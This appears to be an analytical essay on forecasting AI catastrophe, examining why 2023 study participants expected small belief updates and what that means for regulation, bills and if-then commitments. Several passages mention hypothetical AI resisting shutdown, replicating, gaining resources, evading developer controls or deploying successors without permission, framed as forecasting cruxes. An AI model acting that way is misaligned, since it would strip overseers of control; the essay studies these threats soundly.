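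Even an unresolved question provides some evidence as time passes. Yael, the concerned expert whose estimate of catastrophe started at 22.9%, gave this finding a 31.5% chance, and would move to 30.5% if it happened and 19.4% if it didn't. Suppose Yael thought the risk of such a finding was the same in every month until the end of 2030. With none by December 2026, the remaining chance would be about 18%, and Yael's estimate of catastrophe should have fallen to about 21.4%. The drop should be smaller if Yael expected most of the risk to come in the later years, when AI would be more capable. This calculation also leaves out everything else Yael has learned since 2023.

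The third crux is still open because it requires the AI to write the better software "without being asked" and deploy it "without asking for permission". AI already does much of the work of building its successors, but at people's request. Google DeepMind said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). So although the official answer is still "no", a forecaster who cared mainly about AI speeding up AI research has already seen much of the relevant evidence, and much more than one who cared about AI acting without permission.

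The concerned group gave mandatory testing an 80% chance, and it could still happen in time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress that would set up evaluations of advanced models. None of these proposals is law. Several states have passed safety laws, but the crux requires action by the US government. The median participant in each camp expected to learn nothing from the answer.

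A fall in investment was the skeptics' clearest green flag, but investment has risen instead. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). The crux uses a different measure of investment and could still resolve "yes" if there is a crash before 2030. But skeptics now have less reason to expect a slowdown to keep AI weak until 2100.

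Some cruxes can't resolve early. One is whether an AI will forecast more accurately than the median of ten superforecasters "in 2030", so a win before then would not settle it. In early 2026, LEAP asked when AI would overtake superforecasters on an existing benchmark. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the Institute's short summary of the answers left out important detail.

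No published study appears to have asked the 22 participants from 2023, as a group, for new estimates of AI catastrophe. The closest is the Institute's conditional-tree study, which drew its superforecasters from the skeptics and found that two of the seven had become more worried by 2024.

The mathematics question gives researchers a reason to survey the whole group again, because it has a clear answer and the 2023 data record what participants said they would think after a "yes". Participants' estimates today would also reflect three years of other news, so researchers would have to ask them separately how much the proofs had changed their minds.

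## When an estimate is not expected to move, is it resilient, entrenched or facing weak evidence?

Participants in the 2023 study expected most cruxes to move their estimates of AI catastrophe only a little. There are at least five possible explanations for a small expected update:

- The forecaster already holds so much evidence that one more piece adds little.
- The forecaster is unwilling to revise.
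- The crux is about as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.
- The crux would be informative if it happened, but it almost certainly won't.
- The estimate is so close to zero that it has little room to move.

### Separating the parts of an expected update

A forecaster's ordinary answers are enough to check the last three explanations. Bayes's rule converts them into the chance of the crux in each kind of world:

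P(C | U) = P(C) × P(U | C) / P(U)

P(C | not U) = P(C) × (1 − P(U | C)) / (1 − P(U))

Dividing P(C | U) by P(C | not U) gives the likelihood ratio. (Dividing the odds of catastrophe after a "yes" by today's odds gives the same number.) Because the expected rise and the expected fall are equal, the expected update is twice the crux's probability times the size of the change after a "yes". Combining this with the formulas above gives

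expected update = 2 × P(U) × (1 − P(U)) × |P(C | U) − P(C | not U)|

The quantity 2 × P(U) × (1 − P(U)) is the expected update from learning whether the catastrophe happens, so no crux can have a larger expected update. It is 37.5 percentage points for someone at 25%, but only 0.2 points for someone at 0.1%. The difference between the vertical bars is the share of this maximum that the crux provides. That share is small if the crux is almost equally likely whether or not the catastrophe happens, which gives a ratio near 1. It is also small if the crux is unlikely in both cases, and then the ratio can be very far from 1.

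The table applies these formulas to the METR crux, on whether evaluators will find by 2030 that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Anyone can repeat the calculation for the other participants, because the Forecasting Research Institute has published their individual answers.

| Participant | Estimate now | Estimate after the finding | Chance of the finding | Expected update | Chance of the finding if catastrophe is coming / if not | Likelihood ratio |
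|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim (skeptic) | 0.02% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.01 points | 25% / 0.1% | 260 |
| Blake (skeptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 15% | 0.006 points | 16.5% / 15% | 1.1 |
| Flint (skeptic) | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1% | 0.004 points | 1.2% / 1.0% | 1.2 |
| Gus (skeptic) | 0.5% | 5% | 3.5% | 0.3 points | 35% / 3.3% | 10 |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 31.5% | 4.8 points | 42% / 28% | 1.5 |
| Riley (concerned) | 30% | 35% | 55% | 5.5 points | 64% / 51% | 1.3 |
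| Ume (concerned) | 60% | 3% | 6% | 6.8 points | 0.3% / 14.6% | 0.02 |

Kim, Blake and Flint all expect their estimates to move by a hundredth of a percentage point or less, but for different reasons. Kim thinks the finding would be extremely strong evidence but is very unlikely to appear. Even learning whether a catastrophe will happen would move Kim's estimate by only 0.04 percentage points on average. Blake thinks the finding is fairly likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so it would reveal little. Flint considers it unlikely and uninformative.

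The skeptics' median answers resemble Kim's more than Blake's. A rise from 0.1% to 1% implies a likelihood ratio of about 10, compared with Yael's 1.5. By this measure, the median skeptic is more responsive than Yael, and expects their estimate not to move only because the finding seems so unlikely.

However, the ratio of 10 comes from group medians. The skeptics' median individual update, from 0.1% to 0.25%, implies a ratio of 2.5. Blake, whose disagreement with Yael was typical of the study's pairs, has a lower ratio than Yael, and two skeptics would not change their estimates at all. Ume, a concerned participant, has a ratio of 0.02, which is as far from 1 as a ratio of nearly 50, so Ume is more responsive than Gus. The figures therefore support a claim about some skeptics, but not about skeptics in general.

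Resilience and entrenchment are harder to detect, because either can produce a ratio near 1. If Blake's estimate is resilient, the finding should move people who know less than Blake does, and Blake should be able to name the evidence that makes the finding redundant. If the finding is weak evidence, it should move hardly anyone who understands it. If Blake's estimate is entrenched, Blake will revise it by less than Blake's own view of the evidence requires, especially when the news is unwelcome.

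### The case for resilience

Much of the skeptics' evidence concerns how predictions usually turn out and how societies cope with danger. Blake listed earlier alarms that came to little, including the "population bomb" and Y2K, the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. Others pointed out how slowly new technology spreads and how scattered people are. Ike noted that about three quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live in rural areas at a subsistence level, so more than seven million people would remain even if only they survived. A finding about AI's ability to replicate would leave all of this evidence in place, so one alarming result would give someone relying on such a long record little reason to change their estimate.

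The weakness in this argument is its choice of record. A long record of false alarms is strong evidence only if warnings about AI belong in the same category. Concerned participants relied instead on the extinctions of large mammals and other human species after modern humans arrived.

Teshi, a concerned participant, said skeptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants list the things that must go right for it to survive. If a skeptic thinks extinction requires four steps, each with a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is 0.16%. An event proving that one step will happen raises the estimate fivefold, but only to 0.8%. If a concerned participant thinks survival requires three successes, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 49%, and it falls to 36% once one success is certain.

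Both people revise correctly, but their estimates remain far apart. The example fits the study's results, in which alarming events could multiply some skeptics' tiny estimates, while the concerned group's largest changes followed good news, such as a solution to alignment. The example doesn't show that either person's list is right. There may be a route to extinction that skips one of the skeptic's steps, or people may survive without one of the successes the concerned expert considers necessary.

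Some concerned participants' arguments also suggest that events by 2030 could reveal little about 2100. Stella pointed out that a system trained on human data could imitate people in familiar situations but behave differently in new ones. Vincent expected economic growth to remain gradual even as AI approached very dangerous capabilities, because new systems take so long to put into use. On these views, a calm 2030 is likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so it should reassure people only slightly.

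This argument is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that the concerned group's estimates are resilient. If safe and dangerous worlds look much the same until 2030, they also looked much the same until 2023, so AI's behavior up to then can't support an estimate of 25%. Most of the support must come from theory and from comparisons with other species. The estimate may still be right, but it is stable because little evidence is available, rather than because the forecaster already has enough evidence to make it resilient.

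The skeptics' estimates were also less stable than their small expected updates suggest. During the eight-week study, five of the eleven skeptics at least doubled or halved their estimates, not counting one who corrected a typing error. Only one concerned participant did so. One skeptic went from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a period in which AI would be gaining control over people but would not yet be clearly superior. Another doubled an estimate partly because they realized that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the resulting extinction came later.

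As ratios, these two changes are about as large as the 2.5-fold rise the median skeptic expected if evaluators found the dangerous capabilities. An estimate that doubles when someone rereads the definition probably isn't based on much evidence. It could still be resilient to news about AI, since resilience depends on the class of evidence, but it is stable in percentage points largely because it starts so close to zero.

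### The case for entrenchment

The best evidence for entrenchment is that each camp's most informative crux about events by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. Riley, for example, would halve an estimate if three of the five named alignment researchers changed their minds. If people in each camp mainly watch for changes in one another's views, a whole camp could ignore evidence that should change its estimates.

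Rosenberg and colleagues call simple deference to peers "normative" influence. They think the influence is more likely to be "informational", meaning that a peer's change of mind is a sign of new evidence.

A calculation shows how the informational explanation works. Suppose an alarming discovery has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030 if a catastrophe is coming and a 2% chance if it isn't. Suppose also that superforecasters always become worried if the discovery appears, and otherwise have a 3% chance of becoming worried because of fashion or error. They would then have about a 22% chance of becoming worried if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. A skeptic who learns that superforecasters have become worried, but not why, should multiply their own odds of catastrophe by about 4.5.

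Once the skeptic has examined the discovery, the superforecasters' worry should add little. This suggests a way to test the two explanations. A skeptic who sees the discovery and doesn't move, but then moves when the others do, is probably following them. (They may also have learned from the others what the discovery means, so researchers would need to ask why they moved.)

The informational explanation also accounts for why neither camp is interested in the other. People who think their opponents reason badly today can expect them to change their minds for bad reasons in 2030. But relying on peers is risky even when done sensibly, because if every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster to move, the median won't move.

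Other people's opinions led at least two skeptics to raise their estimates during the study, without any new event, so peer influence doesn't always keep estimates where they are. One skeptic doubled an estimate to 0.02% because most participants had higher ones, citing the "wisdom of the crowds". Another raised part of an estimate after discussing it with someone and learning that a person's estimate of the risk was much higher than the skeptic had expected.

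Blake's estimate barely moved. In a recorded call with Wesley, a concerned participant, Blake said that current safeguards for AI didn't seem sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley couldn't see how this was consistent with a risk of one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving most of the probability for outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake said this might be fair. Wesley asked why humans should end up fine in 99% of those outcomes. Blake later compared finding a crux that would really change the estimate to "pinning jello to the wall".

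Accepting an opponent's points without changing one's estimate can be a sign of entrenchment, but inadequate safeguards were only one step in Blake's argument. Blake also doubted that AI could kill such a varied and scattered population before 2100, and expected political institutions to intervene. If Blake already gave safeguards a 50% chance of failing, accepting that they would fail should only double the estimate. To judge whether Blake moved too little, Wesley would have needed to know what probability Blake gave each step before the call.

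Rosenberg and colleagues ask how much beliefs about AI risk depend on explicit arguments, and how much on worldviews that are hard to put into words or on motives unrelated to the truth. They cite research on motivated reasoning, in which people reason toward conclusions they want to reach, and mention professional training, personality and social incentives as other possible influences. Their study did not measure any of these, so it gives no direct evidence that participants were protecting their reputations or careers.

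The evidence for differences in worldview is better. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* summarizes explanations from Ezra Karger, who co-authored the study. Skeptics tend to expect gradual change and to see the world as resilient to catastrophe, while concerned experts expect more abrupt change. The camps also disagree about how well people can coordinate to regulate AI.

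In Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), Matthews concluded that differences in information couldn't explain the dispute and described a deeper disagreement, partly about the burden of proof. Skeptics think that people predicting the end of a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years need extraordinary evidence. Concerned participants think the extraordinary claim is that humans would survive alongside something more intelligent.

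A burden of proof works like a prior probability, the estimate a person starts with before considering the evidence. A skeptic with a very low prior for catastrophe will need strong evidence to reach 25%, even if they respond correctly to each piece. The skeptic is entrenched if they demand more evidence each time some arrives. The 2023 study can't show whether this happened, because participants mostly exchanged arguments and saw little new evidence about AI.

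In 2015 Matthews warned that speculation about AI was distracting the effective altruism movement. Eleven years later, in *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, he wrote that he had obviously been wrong. Someone who had interviewed him every year in between might have called his earlier view resilient or entrenched. His change of mind doesn't show which description was right, because he hadn't recorded in advance how far particular events should move him.

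### Why two firm estimates can't rest on the same evidence

If skeptics at 0.1% and concerned experts at 25% both say their estimates are firm because they rest on a large body of shared evidence, they must have started from different priors or disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose two engineers watch the same 10,000 rocket launches, of which 500 fail. One started with a Beta(1, 999) prior, which averages 0.1%, and the other with a Beta(1, 3) prior, which averages 25%. They now estimate the failure rate at 4.6% and 5.0%. Both estimates are now firm, but they are also close together. For the first engineer's estimate to stay as low as 0.2%, their prior would have needed as much weight as 480,000 launches.

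The same reasoning applies to a one-off event. Estimates of 25% and 0.1% correspond to odds of 1 to 3 and 1 to 999, which differ by a factor of 333. If two people accept the same likelihood ratio for some evidence, it multiplies both sets of odds equally, and the factor stays at 333. The evidence they agree about therefore can't have created the gap. Strong enough evidence will still make the gap unimportant. A likelihood ratio of 1 to 1,000 would lower the estimates to 0.03% and 0.0001%, and both people would then consider a catastrophe very unlikely.

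Different priors and different views of what theoretical arguments can prove are a simpler explanation for two firm estimates staying apart than private evidence, since the participants spent eight weeks sharing theirs. Reasonable people can have different priors because there is no accepted rule for choosing the right one for an unprecedented event. But an estimate held in place by a firm prior isn't resilient in the sense of having a lot of evidence behind it. If both camps claim to be firm, this must be true of at least one of them, and it could be true of both.

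### How to test the explanations

Researchers can learn more by asking forecasters a few extra questions before a crux resolves:

1. How likely is the crux if a catastrophe is coming, and how likely if it isn't? Someone at 0.1% who answers 30% and 3% has accepted a ratio of 10, so a "yes" should raise their estimate to about 1%. If they would raise it only to 0.12%, they should explain why.
2. What would your estimate be after a much stronger version of the event?
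3. What do you already know that makes this event uninformative? What would your estimate be if you didn't know it?
4. Suppose you have studied the new evidence yourself. What would your estimate be if your peers had not reacted to it, and what if they had?
5. Here is the method of a planned test. How reliable is it? (Researchers ask this before anyone knows the result, so that respondents can't judge the method by whether they like the answer.)

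They should also give the same questions to people who know less about AI. The table shows which answers and later revisions would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Answers now | Revisions later |
|---|---|---|
| Much evidence already held | The forecaster can name the evidence, and less informed people expect to move further | Small changes after many different events, in either direction and about as large as predicted |
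| Unwillingness to revise | The forecaster accepts a high ratio but expects little change, or can't name any event that would matter | Smaller changes than the accepted ratio requires, mainly after unwelcome news |
| Weak evidence | The ratio is near 1, but much higher for a stronger version of the event | Little change after the weak version and a large one after the strong version |
| Unlikely crux | The ratio is high and the crux's probability is tiny | A large change, as predicted, if the crux happens |
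| Little room to move | The change is small in percentage points but large as a ratio | An estimate that multiplies several times but is still low |

More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Kim's estimate has little room to move, and Kim also thinks the crux is very unlikely. If METR reports the dangerous capabilities and Kim raises the estimate only to 0.1%, that will contradict Kim's clear prediction. But Kim also said that the size of the change would depend on whether the result was "real" or had merely passed researchers' threshold in a toy model. Kim should therefore say in advance which results would count as real.

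James, another skeptic, is harder to test. James compared humanity to an immune system that reacts when an AI does something bad, so a harmful incident alone wouldn't raise their estimate. It is sensible to treat such incidents as weak evidence, since they could happen in a world that then makes itself safe. But James could use the same reasoning to dismiss almost any incident. Researchers should ask James what a failed response would look like and what their estimate would be after one. If the response then fails in that way and James says some other defense will still work, entrenchment becomes a more likely explanation.

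A single revision can rarely settle the question, because the forecaster may have learned other things at the same time. Someone who is unwilling to revise should repeatedly move less than they predicted, and the shortfall should be larger when the news is unwelcome. Researchers can test this in a skeptic by comparing revisions after alarming events with revisions after reassuring ones. A concerned expert may instead find reassuring news unwelcome, if it suggests that they spent years working on a smaller problem than they thought.

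Researchers don't need to measure revisions to check a skeptic's claim that cruxes are unlikely. If a skeptic gives each of twenty unrelated cruxes a 1% chance, the chance that two or more happen should be less than 2%. If five happen, the skeptic was probably too confident that they wouldn't. The skeptic's expected updates would then have been too small, even if every conditional forecast was right and the skeptic revised exactly as promised.

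## If estimates are not expected to move, should regulators wait?

Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation can cite small expected updates. If the evidence due by 2030 will hardly move anyone's estimate of catastrophe, a government gains little by waiting for it. But a government may also hesitate to base costly rules on estimates that no foreseeable evidence would confirm. Economists have found that the value of waiting for information depends on whether it would change a decision. The size of the expected update doesn't settle that, because even a small change in belief can reverse a decision that a larger one might leave in place.

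### Keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, studied irreversible decisions, such as developing wild land. Suppose a dam would be worth 6, and the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 0 or 10, with equal chances. The valley is worth 5 on average, so building now looks better than preserving it. But developers who wait until they know the valley's value will build if it is 0 and preserve if it is 10, for an average of 8, which is 2 more than they would get by building now. The information would be useless to them if they had already flooded the valley.

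Economists call this gain quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value can't exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole, at least when the choice is all or nothing.

With AI, it isn't obvious which choice corresponds to flooding the valley. A company that publishes a powerful model can't take back the copies people have downloaded, which is a reason to delay the release. But the OECD points out that policy costs can be irreversible too. If a rule leads companies to spend heavily on specialized equipment, repealing it won't recover the money, which is a reason to delay the rule.

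A regulator considering a rule benefits from waiting for new evidence only if at least one possible finding would change the decision and the value of having the evidence outweighs the harm from delay.

### A rule that halves the risk

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100, and a rule would halve its probability at a cost of 8. The rule is worth adopting if the risk is above 16%, because half of 16 is 8. At 25%, it prevents an expected loss of 12.5 for a net gain of 4.5. (The 25% has to be the risk without the rule. Real forecasts already allow for some chance that governments will act.)

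Now suppose the regulator could first learn the answer to a crux like the one Rosenberg and colleagues gave as an example of a concerned participant's best question.

| | Chance | New estimate | Net gain from the rule | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crux happens | 20% | 6.2% | −4.9 | No rule |
| Crux doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 6.85 | Adopt the rule |

Waiting yields 0.8 × 6.85 = 5.48, which is about 1.0 more than acting now. All of that gain comes from the 20% chance of avoiding an unnecessary rule.

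This calculation assumes that a later rule would work as well as an early one. If a later rule keeps only a share *k* of the effect, waiting yields 0.8 × (14.85*k* − 8), which exceeds the 4.5 from acting now only if *k* is at least about 92%. The regulator should therefore act now if more than roughly 8% of the danger would come before the answer arrives, or if companies would have released models by then that no rule could recall.

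In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes quasi-option value from the option value used by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already chosen to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of waiting. If the later rule would keep 95% of its effect, the answer is worth about 1.0 to a regulator who waits, but delay loses about 0.6, so the net gain from waiting is about 0.4. A regulator who considered only the quasi-option value would wait too often.

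Regulators can also adopt a rule now and repeal it later. If companies would have spent only 2 of the 8 by the time the answer arrived, adopting the rule now and repealing it if the crux happened would yield 5.08. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if a later rule kept at least about 97% of its effect. The case for waiting is weaker when a rule is cheaper to repeal.

### Changes in belief that don't change the decision

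The forecaster at 20% from earlier examples gives a crux a 35% chance, and would move to 28% if it happened and 15.7% if it didn't. Adopting the rule now yields an expected net benefit of 2. After a "no", the estimate would be just below the 16% threshold, so dropping the rule would save only about 0.15. Because a "no" has a 65% chance, the expected gain from waiting is about 0.1. If the rule cost 7 instead of 8, the threshold would be 14%, and the forecaster would adopt the rule after either answer, so learning the answer would not affect the decision. The crux's value of information (VOI) on the log scale would be 0.0045 at either cost.

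The stronger crux can also be worthless. If the rule costs 3, the regulator at 25% would adopt it whatever the answer, and if it costs 15, the regulator would never adopt it. The crux is worth most, about 1.9, when the rule costs 12.5, where the threshold for adopting it equals the regulator's current estimate.

A skeptic's estimate of 0.1% is so far below the break-even point of 16% that the rule would not be justified even if METR found the dangerous capabilities. The rule costs 8, and today it would prevent an expected loss of 0.05. If METR's finding raised the skeptic's estimate to 1%, the rule would prevent 0.5. Even at 5%, the estimate Gus and Kim would reach after such a finding, it would prevent only 2.5.

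That result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the cost of the rule. If the rule costs $8 billion, then a loss of 100 is only $100 billion, which is far too little for human extinction. At the skeptic's current estimate of 0.1%, the rule is worth adopting if the loss is above $16 trillion. At 1%, the estimate after the red flag, the loss needs to be above only $1.6 trillion. With a loss of $5 trillion, the skeptic would reject the rule today but would expect to gain $17 billion by adopting it after the red flag. With a loss of $20 trillion, the skeptic should adopt it without waiting for evidence.

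A small expected update is therefore a reason to decide now, using the present estimate, if no likely answer would move that estimate across the threshold. In this example, a concerned expert would then adopt the rule, and a skeptic who puts the loss at 100 would reject it. If forecasters underestimate how far evidence will move them, as some experiments suggest, these calculations understate the value of waiting.

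### Does expecting to learn justify more caution?

In the worked example, the regulator is neutral toward risk and the rule is all or nothing. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a more general case, in which people choose how much to use a substance whose harm builds up over time, such as carbon dioxide. They compared two societies that face the same risk, except that scientists in one will learn more about it later, and asked whether that society should use less of the substance today than the other.

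A society that will learn can adjust its later use to what scientists find, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to make sacrifices now, which favors using more. But because its later use will depend on those findings, its future is also less certain, which is a reason to be careful and use less.

The balance depends on the function *v* that gives the value of each level of consumption, *c*. Risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how strongly people dislike uncertainty. Prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more they save when the future becomes less certain. If the harm has only two possible sizes, expecting better science justifies using less today only if *P* is greater than 2*A*. Under the standard assumption of constant relative risk aversion, γ, *A* is γ/*c* and *P* is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates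 of γ from 0.1 to 100.

In their simulations with γ at 0.5, better information cut early use from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if society could not reduce the stock of the substance faster than it naturally decayed. With γ at 2 and no such constraint, better information increased early use. Gollier and Treich later concluded in *Option Value and Precaution* that the option-value argument for precaution has a "weak economic basis" because other effects like these intervene. The model measures harm as lost consumption, so it suits pollution better than extinction. Still, it gives reason not to assume that the prospect of better AI safety research must favor either delay or haste.

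*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a case closer to AI, in which society learns about a new technology's dangers over time. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually speeding up later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when technical progress is faster. Companies that don't bear all the damage will adopt the technology too quickly. The model therefore supports slowing adoption while people learn, rather than letting companies adopt freely while regulators wait.

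### Demanding evidence first

All these calculations start from a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate asteroid risk from physics and records of smaller impacts. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider these probabilities guesses. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a guess doesn't provide one.

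Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record also cannot show which forecaster to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts using the log score, or a trillion using the Brier score. This is a good argument against trusting anyone's choice between 0.1% and 0.001%, but a weaker one against trusting an estimate of 25%. By the same rough calculation, a few hundred forecasts would be enough to show that someone who never went below 25% was the worse forecaster, though skill on ordinary questions might not carry over to questions about AI extinction.

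Narayanan and Kapoor also say that hardly any evidence can change anyone's beliefs about this risk. The small updates expected in the 2023 study are consistent with that claim, but the skeptics' red flags are not.

The essay places the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and recommends policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. In the worked example, a rule that also prevented 7.9 worth of ordinary cyberattacks would have a net cost of only 0.1, and the threshold would fall from 16% to 0.2%, which is the estimate of Blake, one of the skeptics. Such policies are attractive because they avoid most of the dispute over probabilities, but they may not be enough if the risk is high. A reader points out in a comment under the essay that uncertainty also undermines the essay's confident claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

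The International AI Safety Report, which a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared or too late to prevent the harm. In the worked example, adopting the rule when the crux would have shown it to be unnecessary causes a net loss of 4.9. The loss from waiting depends on how much the delay reduces the rule's effect.

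In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose starting with policies that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such policies.

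Waiting doesn't resolve a crux by itself. METR, for example, can't find dangerous capabilities in a model that it isn't allowed to test. Most participants in the 2023 study considered a testing requirement uninformative in itself, but it could supply the answers to several questions that they did consider informative.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, emphasize gathering evidence more than the 2024 essay did. They take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, and plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research, to get early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and his colleagues acknowledge that slowing change can provide valuable time, but call society's resilience the most neglected defense. Resilience also raises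 the value of waiting, because a society that can absorb harm loses less if regulation comes late.

### Deciding in advance what to do

Governments can reduce the harm from waiting by choosing their response before the evidence arrives. Holden Karnofsky set out this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or government commits to putting particular safeguards in place if AI reaches a particular capability, and to delaying development or deployment if those safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure users couldn't get that help.

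Such a commitment is the policy counterpart of a conditional forecast. Someone who doubts that a capability will appear soon gives up little by accepting it, and someone who expects the capability gets a promise to rely on. The commitment works only if people can detect the capability in time and whoever made the promise keeps it.

Companies' own commitments are vulnerable on the last point. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article from the campaign group ControlAI, describes OpenAI's announcement in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in OpenAI's safety framework. Days later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team responsible for deciding whether a model had reached such a threshold. OpenAI could assign the work to other staff and still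 apply the safeguards, but outsiders have less reason to rely on a commitment when the company can reorganize the staff who decide whether a threshold has been reached.

State laws don't yet go much further. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Requiring companies to report incidents gives the government evidence without committing it to a response.

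The main federal proposals would add the power to stop a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress. Anthropic has also promoted its own draft, which Bot Mutiny summarizes in *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

| Proposal | What would justify stopping a model | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
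| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger", or failure to meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | No evidence of danger needed, since a model can't be released without approval | Licensing, with independent organizations checking models |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A judgment that the model is dangerous | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
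| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Evaluators must report such a risk within 72 hours |

Anthropic's draft has the most explicit trigger, but that trigger is hard to meet. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. If METR found that a model could replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown, the government would probably still have to show that damage on that scale was imminent. By then, the government could have lost much of the benefit of acting early.

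The phrase "serious and immediate danger" comes from *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office. It leaves officials to decide which evidence would qualify. An earlier House bill, described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), also leaves that decision to officials, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. This discretion lets officials respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but they may also choose not to act. Such a power is therefore weaker than an if-then commitment, which specifies both the evidence and the response.

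*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closer to Karnofsky's idea. It proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and agencies would publish them within six months.

Licensing under the MONITOR Act reverses the usual default by making the developer wait for approval, so slow evidence burdens the company instead of the public. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but criticize its timing. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in early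 2027, those measures would begin in the second half of 2028. In the worked example, it would be better to adopt a rule at once if such a delay would reduce its effect by more than 8%.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a different kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the most advanced development. Under one proposal, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This applies option value to AI development itself, since it gives evaluators time to learn about a model before developers take a step that may be hard to reverse. Regulators would have to define "much stronger", but this trigger is easier to observe than an imminent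 catastrophe.

Amodei opposes a general pause. He writes that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". This is an if-then commitment that doesn't specify what evidence would trigger it. If he named the test results that would change his mind, and the risk he would then estimate, outsiders could check whether Anthropic kept its promise.

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that prospects for federal legislation could improve when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, although the White House may be unreceptive.

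### When each camp is waiting for different evidence

A government that waits for evidence to settle the argument has to consider which camp that evidence would persuade. Each camp in the 2023 study was watching mainly for changes of mind among its own peers, which could leave the other camp's views unchanged. A government that waits for both camps to agree could still be waiting long after one of them has seen all the evidence it needs.

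Disagreement can still make a crux more useful to a government than to either side. Suppose Yael, the concerned expert at 22.9%, and Blake, the skeptic at 0.20%, are each considering the rule that costs 8 and halves a loss of 100. Yael would move to 30.5% after the METR finding and 19.4% without it. Both estimates are above the rule's break-even point of 16%, so Yael would adopt it either way. Blake would reject it either way, so the finding has no decision value for either of them.

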